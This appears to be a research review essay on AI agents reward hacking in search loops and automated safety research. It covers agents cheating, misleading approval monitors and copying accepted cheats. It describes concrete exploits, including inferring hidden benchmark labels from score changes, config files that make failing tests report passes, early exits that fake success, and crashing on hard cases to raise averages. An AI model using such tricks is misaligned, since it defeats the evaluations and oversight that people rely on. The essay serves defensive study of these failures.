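$$A' = \begin{cases} A + \frac{1}{n} & \text{if the original answer was wrong,} \\ A - \frac{1}{n} & \text{if it was right.} \end{cases}$$

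With only two possible labels, either result reveals the correct one, so the agent learns one label from each query after the first. The first score gives the total number of correct answers, which lets the agent infer the last label without another query, so $n$ queries reveal all $n$ labels.

For example, an agent that gets 700 of 1,000 items right starts at 70.0%. Changing one answer moves the score to 70.1% or 69.9%. After 1,000 queries, the agent can submit a perfect set of answers without training a model.

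An agent can do this with fewer queries by changing several answers at once. It splits the items into groups of four. In each group, it changes the answers to items 1, 2 and 4, then 1, 3 and 4, then 2, 3 and 4, starting from the original answers each time. Each score reveals how many of the three original answers were wrong, and only one pattern of errors fits all three counts. This reduces the total to 751 queries. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 101 queries, because each score has at most 1,001 possible values, so it carries less than 10 bits of information.

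Rounding the score to a whole percentage point hides the effect of most single changes, but an agent can still find out which answers are right. It keeps changing answers until the displayed score falls from 70% to 69%, which means the number of correct answers has just dropped from 695 to 694. It then goes back to the version with 695 correct and changes one other answer at a time. The displayed score is 69% if the original answer was right and 70% if it was wrong. Since 70% of the answers are right, each change in the first step reduces the number of correct answers by 0.4 on average, so that step takes about 15 extra queries.

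A limit on queries is more effective. With 10 queries, an agent that changes one answer at a time learns nine labels. If its original answers to those items were coin-flip guesses, correcting them raises its score by an average of 4.5 answers, or 0.45 percentage points on a 1,000-item test. With 100 queries, the gain is about 5 points. The five labels an agent inferred in the experiment would add only 0.25 points on a test of this size, so the hack does little damage unless agents repeat it.

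Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was very strict, at about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same hacks. Some loops instead return a single bit of feedback for each candidate. Another option is to stop agents from submitting individual answers.

### Ten alignment failures

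The second project took that option. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behavior in small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026). For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared the results.

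Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. If an untrained model scores $s_0$ on a benchmark and the trained model scores $s$, the method closes a share $(s - s_0)/(1 - s_0)$ of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

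| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
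| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### Safeguards against gaming

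The agents submitted trained models, and a separate evaluator ran each model on test items the agents never saw. An agent could not change the answer to one chosen item, which blocks the label-inference hack described above.

Before training, each agent also had to write a short paper describing its method. One monitor, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or text generated by a larger model. Another monitor compared the code with the paper. The evaluator did not score code that had changed after approval. For each failure, the researchers kept an extra benchmark hidden by storing its data under a user account the agents could not read. They also tested the selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behavior and a judge scores the replies.

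The agents saw the scores of about 160 methods per failure and built on the best ones, which can cause adaptive overfitting even if an agent never sees the test examples. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's claim that an agent cannot overfit a benchmark in this situation is therefore too strong. Still, the other tests suggest that much of the improvement was real. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the selected methods did better under Petri in almost every case.

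The last gains in score may have added little safety. In Petri's audits for deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the top-ranked method was only slightly safer than the middle one, at 2.1 against 2.5. The researchers audited just four methods for each of these two failures, so they cannot say why the safety gains flattened.

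A method can also score well on a hidden benchmark but work only in some settings. In a separate experiment on prompt injection, the agents saw scores from one benchmark instead of three. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the hidden one. But on the two omitted benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%.

Some methods made a model look safer by making it less useful. In a larger experiment, agents trained GLM-4-32B, an open model, to improve on ten safety measures at once. The highest-scoring candidate reached 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best candidate that passed every check scored 21.6. Without the check on refusals, the loop would have selected the first candidate, which scored higher partly because it refused more requests.

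The main experiments used a looser check on general abilities, which could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points on a test. The winning methods lowered the models' instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

Another experiment came closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was used for both the score the agent optimized and the final result, so no independent test confirmed this comparison.

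### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

The paper cautions that this is not a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The scoring rule probably widened the difference, because an idea that failed to improve one benchmark scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen those results might have fixed the problem.

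Anthropic gives deception as an example, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. The agents' figure is the average of their best results over several runs, but the humans' figure is the average of six ideas, including the weak ones. Anthropic also reports a much smaller lead for the agents' best method, which performed 20% better than the best human proposal.

### How often the agents cheated

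After the runs, monitors built on Claude models read the record of each method, including the agent's written reasoning. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In 10, it created training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None became the reported method.

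The true rate may be higher, because the monitors can miss cheating that an agent does not mention in its reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of it but warns that this may not hold for future models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Wen and colleagues did not report a rate for the earlier project, so it is also unclear how much the new safeguards helped.

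### Starting hints and the variety of proposals

When agents can read each other's results, they may all settle on the same idea. Both projects tested whether different starting points prevent this. They sorted the proposed methods into families and measured variety by Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of methods in family $k$. If all methods belong to one family, $H$ is 0 bits. If they are spread evenly over eight families, it is 3 bits.

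Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent received a different and deliberately vague hint, such as to use interpretability tools or to change the weights of the training examples. The other team received no hints, and its agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with hints continued to try varied approaches and reached the PGR of 0.97, while the team without hints reached a PGR almost three times the human baseline of 0.23. The difference is large, but it comes from only one team of each kind.

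In the later project, the starting points were complete human ideas, and they made the methods more varied only at first. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran three kinds of team on jailbreaks, seven times each. When a team's five agents each started from a different idea, the early entropy across method families was 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 bits when all five shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 92% of methods coming from one family and 8% from another. The teams given no human idea had the highest average final score, though the differences were within the margin of error.

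The form of the hint may explain why the results differ. An agent given a vague direction has to develop its own version, while an agent given a complete idea can test it and drop it, as the agents in the later project were allowed to do. Wen and colleagues also found that a large set of specific ideas, written by Claude in advance, led to much worse results than vague directions. But the two projects used different tasks and models, and neither compared vague and specific hints under otherwise identical conditions. Neither project measured whether variety made cheating more or less common.

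## Earlier cheats in the record the model reads

The workers in the tennis loop could read the doubtful changes that earlier workers had made, and the automated alignment researchers could read one another's results. Neither project tested whether seeing a cheat makes a model more likely to cheat. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agent sessions. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that Vaid fixed each design and analysis before running it. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

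### Tests that no honest program can pass

Vaid took the tasks from ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built from existing coding benchmarks by having a language model alter the tests to contradict the written task. For example, if a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test expects 3. A program can pass that test only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate.

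How often a model cheats depends heavily on the context. On problems with two contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain any flawed test. On larger software tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to stop and call for a human reduced its rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

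Vaid similarly instructed agents not to alter or bypass the tests or write special cases for test inputs. An agent that could not complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. A typical cheat returned the wrong answer that the faulty test expected, but only for that test's input. A program flagged suspected cheats, and language models checked them without knowing which condition the agent was in.

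Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, the record labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Because every correct program failed the faulty test, correct programs were labeled "rejected" while cheats were labeled "accepted".

### The effect of one accepted cheat

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who received an empty record without it. The sentence raised cheating even though cheating was still explicitly banned, and many search loops also give their proposers an acceptance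 rule.

In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the record. Some problems tempt more agents to cheat than others, so accepted cheats were more likely to appear where cheating was already common. Vaid avoided this bias in other experiments by planting the record:

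| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first example accounted for most of the increase. Accepted cheats also raised the cheating rate in the other OpenAI models that Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions where it could see an accepted cheat. The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the detailed results apply to that model.

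Agents also copied cheats more often when other agents had written them (48 of 84 sessions) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84). The real output of earlier rounds may therefore influence a proposer more than an example that a researcher invents for a safety test.

### Permission or method

Vaid considers two ways an accepted cheat might lead to more cheating. It may act as permission by showing the agent that the system accepts cheats. It may also supply a method, since the agent sees code that passes a test no correct program can pass. Withdrawing the approval should return cheating to its usual level if only permission matters, and should have no effect if only the method matters.

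Vaid made single changes to records that contained an accepted cheat:

| Change to the record | Model | Cheating before the change | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add that an audit reversed the acceptance and the cheater was penalized | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
| Remove the sentence about acceptance | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 81% |
| Remove the labels | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 88% |
| Say that the record is for information only | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 80% |
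| Admit that the test is faulty | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| Admit that the test is faulty | GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 81% |

Approval matters, because withdrawing it reduced cheating. But most agents still copied a cheat after reading that the agent that wrote it had been penalized. In another experiment, with no labels and no sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a cheat. With an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated. These two figures come from different experiments, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the code itself had a strong effect.

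This effect persisted even when a reviewer caught the cheats. A second copy of GPT-5.6 Luna read 172 cheats and rejected all but one. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated.

The evidence from inside the models is weaker. Agents often cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning, but that reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision. Vaid also measured the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B on a scale where 0 matched working alone and 1 matched being told that cheating was allowed. The activity scored 0.49 with an accepted cheat and 0.35 with an unlabeled one, and the margins of error overlapped.

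An agent can also learn from the acceptance sentence what the system rewards, and could act on that without believing that cheating is allowed. Vaid's experiments do not show whether agents respond to this information or to perceived permission. The difference affects the remedy in a search loop, because a designer can easily tell the proposer that cheating is forbidden but usually has to reveal something about what earns a high score.

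### New problems and larger networks

Seeing a cheat could also change what an agent does later. In the same conversation, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Many of the agents that saw a cheat had presumably also cheated on the first problem, so they may have been repeating their own behavior as much as their teammate's.

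The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes (39% against 32%). This is a reason to start each round of a search with a fresh session, provided the notes and code do not contain the cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent read the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted correct code. When these honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

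Copying may explain only part of this. In a separate experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated 14% of the time, while agents with an empty record almost never did. An agent can infer from a record of honest failures that the legitimate approach does not work. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, so cheating does not always carry over from one problem to another.

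### Warnings

Honest agents could reduce cheating by naming the faulty test and repeating the rule in the team's chat. When the record contained an unlabeled cheat, one such warning reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In a similar experiment with a larger team, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

Warnings helped much less when the record labeled the cheat as accepted. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record had that label and 20% if it had none. Vaid concludes that warnings should arrive before the system accepts a cheat. But the experiment compared two finished records and did not vary when the warning arrived, so the label may matter more than the timing.

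*A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure. According to Vaid, agents in these swarms reported a cheat to the group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Vaid suggests that such reports could fail because a cheat was accepted earlier. The lack of tools is a simpler explanation with a different remedy, which is to let agents suspend a suspicious result until someone checks it.

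### A different ranking of models

Another study found nearly the opposite ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated on programming tasks, then showed the resulting programs to other models and counted how often those models cheated.

One of the trained models usually added a configuration file that made the test software report failed tests as passes. Another usually ended the program early with a signal that the software took for success. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter evaluator that the trick could not fool. These are the rates after a model had read five programs from one of the two trained models:

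| Model reading the programs | Cheating after the configuration-file examples | Cheating after the early-exit examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The configuration file spread more easily than the early exit, perhaps because it looks like ordinary test setup that a programmer might reuse, while an early exit has no obvious connection to the task.

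The two studies used different versions of the models, and they differ in other ways that could change the ranking. Hu and colleagues did not forbid cheating in the prompts for these models, and they showed them programs written for other tasks. Vaid's agents were explicitly told not to cheat, and they saw cheats for the problem they were working on.

Vaid's agents could also run the tests before submitting, which may matter a great deal. When Hu and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 the test output after a failure and let it try again, it cheated on 14.5% of the tasks it had first failed if it had read three configuration-file examples, and on 24.9% if it had read ten. A model that ignores a cheat on its first attempt may use it after honest attempts fail, so doing well in a test with one attempt per task does not show that a proposer is safe.

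### When cheats spread faster than honest work

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common as agents learn from one another. Suppose a share $x_t$ of the passing programs are cheats, and the next agent reads $k$ of them chosen at random. When $x_t$ is small, the chance that it reads a cheat is about $kx_t$. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that an agent cheats after reading exactly one, and $u_0$ the chance that it passes without cheating after reading none. If agents never cheat without an example, the share of cheats in the next set of passing programs is approximately

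$$x_{t+1} \approx \mathcal{R}\,x_t, \qquad \mathcal{R} = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

Rare cheats spread if $\mathcal{R}$ is greater than 1 and fade if it is less than 1. For example, suppose an agent reads five earlier programs and has a 10% chance of copying a cheat when one of the five is a cheat. If it passes honestly 80% of the time, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.625. On harder tasks, where it passes honestly only 25% of the time, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2. The chance of copying is the same in both cases, but fewer honest programs pass on the harder tasks, so cheats make up a larger share of the record.

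Chains of agents mostly behaved as the formula predicts. Each agent read passing programs from the agent before it, and the original cheating model took part only at the start. Honest programs generally diluted the cheats on the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks, early-exit cheats spread through chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. Later agents placed the exit inside otherwise normal code and added increasingly persuasive comments to justify it. Hu and colleagues estimated $\mathcal{R}$ at 3.40 (uncertainty range 1.44 to 6.34) for cheats with such comments and below 1 for cheats without them.

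They then mixed correct programs into the hard-task chains. The formula predicted that cheats would start to decline when correct programs made up about 53% of the candidates. Cheats persisted when the share was 36% and declined at 53% and 69%.

Under the same formula, a reviewer that accepts a share $a_H$ of cheats and $a_N$ of other passing programs multiplies $\mathcal{R}$ by $a_H/a_N$. With $\mathcal{R}$ at 3.40, the reviewer can stop the spread only if it accepts cheats less than 29% as often as other passing programs. In the experiments, language-model reviewers caught most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when told that the code had passed its tests. A loop that uses a reviewer should probably hide the candidate's score from the reviewer.

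### From team records to search archives

Like Vaid's team record, a search archive shows a model earlier work on the same task along with a sign of approval. AlphaEvolve's example prompt includes an earlier program, its scores, and a statement that it performed well. The effects of approval and of working code could both occur with such an archive.

The rates may be lower, though, because a proposer can usually raise its score honestly, an option Vaid's tasks never offered. In another of Hu and colleagues' experiments, a model read one program from a cheating agent and three from honest agents, then wrote a final answer. When the cheating program had passed and none of the honest ones had, Claude Opus 4.7's final answer was a cheat in 42.7% of cases with the early-exit examples and 23.1% with the configuration-file examples. When at least one honest program had also passed, nearly every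 model cheated in less than 1% of cases.

Selection could raise the rates. Vaid's teams shared a record but did not evolve candidates, so a cheat survived only if another agent chose to use it. In a loop such as AlphaEvolve, the proposer edits a parent program, and a cheat in the parent remains unless the edit changes it. A model that would never copy a cheat could therefore still pass one on without noticing. The loop also shows the model high-scoring programs more often. If it is $s$ times as likely to show a given cheat as a given honest program, the same reasoning gives a spread factor of about $s\mathcal{R}$ while cheats are rare.

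Cheats have come to dominate archives in real runs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), the worst run on a transaction-scheduling task ended with the same exploit in all 69 of its highest-scoring distinct programs. More than a third of all candidates in that run had the same score as the exploit. The paper attributes the spread to selection, but it does not separate programs that inherited the exploit from those in which the language model copied or rediscovered it.

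An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) examined agents that repeatedly optimized code. The share of cases where the visible score improved without a gain on the real task rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This measure includes ordinary overfitting, so the rise need not come from copying earlier cheats.

Selecting agents for a score does not always favor those that cheat, at least on tasks outside the search. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents that a loop had selected by a numerical grade. Later agents cheated less often on 38 test cases involving code for graphics chips, a kind of task the grade had not covered. The paper could not identify which changes caused the decline.

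### Removing flagged candidates from the parent pool

One response is to stop the search from building on cheats. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary search loop that does this. Coding agents write the candidates. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. The loop bars candidates judged to be exploits from becoming parents.

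Vesper can also give its agents a database of earlier programs, scores, explanations and ideas for improvement. Ishibashi and colleagues tested the review and the database on the problem of placing 26 circles in a unit square without overlap to maximize the sum of their radii. Each setup had two runs with a budget of 40 million tokens, and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini did all the reviewing.

| Model writing the candidates | Review | Database | Best valid score | Average number of candidates | Flagged as cheats |
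|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | yes | yes | 2.63110 | 568 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | yes | no | 2.63599 | 338 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | no | yes | 2.63599 | 742 | not measured |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | no | no | 2.63599 | 452 | not measured |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | yes | yes | 2.61232 | 87 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | yes | no | 2.62721 | 101 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | no | yes | 2.63598 | 90 | not measured |
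| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | no | no | 2.63586 | 110 | not measured |

The figures in Ishibashi and colleagues' paper do not support their claim that the review improved the results of GPT-5.2 Codex. With the review, the best valid score was unchanged when agents had no database and lower when they had one. The review also used part of the budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates. The best scores were already slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635, so this problem left little room to show a benefit.

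The review did keep false winners out of the results. Without it, the highest raw score from GPT-5.2 Codex was above 10 billion, which is impossible. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so their radii $r_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \;\le\; \sqrt{26\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88.$$

For the runs without a review, the researchers discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best. This removed the absurd scores, but it would miss a cheat with a believable score, such as 2.64. Checking that every circle lies inside the square and overlaps no other would catch false packings at any score, as long as the candidate cannot alter the check.

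The reviewer flagged about twice as many of GPT-5.2 Codex's candidates when the model could read the database. This fits Vaid's finding that a record of earlier work can encourage cheating, but two runs per setup are too few to establish the effect. One undetected cheat with many descendants could produce much of the difference. Ishibashi and colleagues also do not report how often the reviewer was wrong, so a higher rate of flags may not mean more cheating.

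Vaid left for future research whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops other agents from copying it, and Vesper does not answer that question. Vesper adds only approved candidates to the database, but its agents work in linked copies of one code repository, where they might still find rejected versions unless the loop deletes or hides them. To test the effect of removal, researchers would need to bar the same rejected cheats from use as parents in every run and let agents read them in only half of the runs.

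Removing cheats during the search can still matter when filtering at the end would leave nothing useful. In Vesper's circle-packing runs, discarding impossible scores afterward left good programs. But the audit in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* had to drop three transaction-scheduling runs because all the top-scoring programs in their archives used the exploit.

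## Showing the model which loopholes are closed

Vesper bars individual cheats from becoming parents. A designer can also ban the method behind a cheat, and then has to decide whether to tell the proposer about the ban. Showing the proposer a list of bans reduces wasted proposals, but it also reveals which exploits have worked and how far the repairs extend.

Exclusion rules include both such bans and rules that leave certain runs or data out of the score. The second kind changes what the evaluator counts rather than limiting what a candidate may do, so a candidate can benefit from it without breaking any ban.

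### A growing list of patches

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that adds a ban after every successful exploit. Its benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated environments governed by written rules, such as tax law or the terms of a credit card. A model writes a plan and a simulator scores the outcome. An exploit is a plan that obeys the rules as written but defeats their purpose. In 32 environments, the rules are real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. The researchers planted loopholes in another 20, then retold those 20 in invented worlds to make the last 20.

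The model can see the list of bans, which Liu and colleagues call patches. Its prompt in round $t$ is

$$x^{(t)} = (\mathcal{R}, \mathcal{P}_t, \psi),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the regulation and the task, $\mathcal{P}_t$ is the current list of patches and $\psi$ is the scoring criteria. The prompt template prints the patches in a section marked as constraints. The model cannot see how the simulator turns plans into outcomes, or the real amendments that the researchers use to check the results. After each round, a language model writes a patch for every successful exploit and the loop adds it to $\mathcal{P}_t$. The list is therefore a history of the loop's own exploits, rewritten as prohibitions.

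A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. A plan that the list does not forbid earns 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it does not, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the round. Even a mediocre permitted plan therefore earns more than one that repeats a patched exploit.

Most proposers described so far have fixed weights, but here reinforcement learning updates the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, after each round. The main runs had ten rounds of six plans per environment.

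### Training compared with prompting

Liu and colleagues compared the trained model with three methods that leave the weights fixed and use the same number of plans. Best-of-N draws all the plans at once, with no feedback from patches. IterPrompt works in rounds and shows the model the growing list. EvoPrompt has a model combine and alter earlier plans, and keeps those that score highest. The table gives the share of known loopholes that each method found.

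| Method | Historical rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| IterPrompt | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Training gave the best result only on the historical rules. The trained model's plans were also more accurate on those rules, with 90.9% matching a known loophole, compared with 78.7% for EvoPrompt. But Best-of-N found more than half of the historical loopholes without training or patches, so much of the result comes from what the model already knew or could work out. The model may have read about these loopholes in pretraining, since they are publicly documented. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, calls the high scores unsurprising because the tasks mostly measure capability.

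A language model also ran the simulations and decided which plans matched which loopholes. Human annotators agreed with 93 of 100 sampled matches, so matching errors are unlikely to explain the larger differences.

Liu and colleagues also asked the model directly to hack each system, without giving it the scoring criteria, and it often refused. When they asked for a high-scoring plan instead, it almost never refused, and many of the plans exploited loopholes. A proposer's refusal to write an exploit on request is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave in a search. The experiment does not show whether asking directly finds fewer loopholes, because they used the direct request only to measure refusals.

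### Whether patching ended the exploitation

To see what happens as patches accumulate, Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five historical environments. In each, the loop found 12 to 65 distinct loopholes and wrote 12 to 58 patches. The highest scores came in rounds 0, 1, 12, 36 and 50, and later exploits never scored as high, but new loopholes kept appearing. Many patches banned a visible feature of an exploit and left its mechanism intact, and later plans often kept the mechanism while using the patches' wording. Patching mostly shifted the exploitation into new forms that scored lower.

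It may eventually have done more than that. In the last round, no plan passed the loop's checks in four of the five environments, and one plan in six (17%) passed in the fifth. These numbers are too small to show whether the patches had finally closed the loopholes. The paper also does not report how many honest plans the patches rejected, and a list of 58 bans could reject many.

The environment based on American drug-patent law gives an example of exploitation moving to other loopholes as earlier ones are closed. The loop's early patches followed the order of real reforms, from a 2003 statute to a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed. This is one selected case, and the model may have known the history of these reforms.

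Raising the penalties in the scoring criteria as much as 20-fold delayed the first exploit but barely changed how many historical loopholes the model found. The penalties applied to bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, so a plan that avoided those outcomes incurred no penalty.

Deleting the patch list would not undo the training. In the best case, a model trained only on the historical rules found over 15 percentage points more loopholes in the other environments than models trained directly on those environments.

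### Runs that do not count

A rule that excludes some runs from the score can create a new loophole. Suppose a program solves 60 of 70 easy cases and 5 of 30 hard ones, for a score of 65%. A new version is identical except that it crashes on every hard case. If the rule excludes crashed runs, the new version scores about 86%, even though it solves fewer cases.

| How the evaluator treats crashes | Original program | Version that crashes on hard cases |
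|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 65/100 = 65% | 60/70 = 85.7% |
| Counts them as failures | 65/100 = 65% | 60/100 = 60% |

Leaving out a group of cases raises the average whenever the program does worse on that group than overall. Here it solves 16.7% of the hard cases and 65% of all cases. A program that crashes on every case except one it is sure to solve scores 100%. Requiring at least 90 completed cases limits the gain, but a program that crashes on ten cases it would have failed still raises its score from 65% to 72.2% (65/90).

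Evaluators have good reason to leave out crashes, since machines sometimes fail through no fault of the program. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how often coding agents open files containing leaked answers. They retried failed runs twice and excluded any that failed again. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 30 of 87 completed runs, or 34.5%. Including the two excluded runs would have put the rate between 33.7% and 36.0%, and the agent gained nothing by crashing.

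In a search loop, a candidate gains by crashing. A safer rule is to retry a crashed case twice and count a third crash as a failure. If the machine fails at random on 2% of runs, three failures in a row will happen on only about one case in 125,000, so the rule will almost never penalize a program for the machine's random failures.

In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang and colleagues gave failed evaluations the worst possible score during a search for programs that solve logic puzzles. They also kept unfinished runs in their final comparison. On puzzles with 2,560 variables, the baseline program solved 79 of 200 within 25 million steps, so they reported its median as more than 25 million steps. Taking the median of only the solved puzzles would have made the baseline look faster.

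Hard cases can also be missing because nobody ran them. One of the scoring formulas in that project predicted performance on large puzzles from results on smaller ones. It put a program that the loop had tested only up to 320 variables in second place, ahead of one that had handled 1,810. A ranking that combined many formulas, including some that rewarded demonstrated performance on large puzzles, put the first program in 172nd place.

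Whether to disclose a scoring rule depends on what the rule rewards. Telling the model that crashes count as failures helps it avoid them and gives it nothing to exploit. But if the average omits crashes, disclosing this shows the model that it can raise the score by crashing on hard cases. The designer should change such a rule rather than hide it. The model could infer the rule from feedback such as "60 correct out of 70 scored", and even a program that crashed on the hard cases by accident would score well and enter the archive.

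### How agents respond to a ban

The experiment by Roth and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of telling a model what is banned. They added a folder with the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, then varied only the warning in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs with no warning and in 15.9% after a general warning about vulnerabilities. A warning about an information leak lowered the rate to 5.7%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files lowered it to zero.

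Three of the other four models also opened the files less often as the warnings became more specific. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% after the general warning and was still 16.3% when the prompt explicitly banned reading the folder. The rise could be chance, since it is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. Under the explicit ban, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in the folder and then reasoned that the prompt prohibited reading them but not running them.

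Roth and colleagues describe the folder's README file as a notice not to explore, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. Some agents in the no-warning condition may therefore not have known that the files were off limits. If so, a clear ban would look more effective at stopping deliberate cheating than it is.

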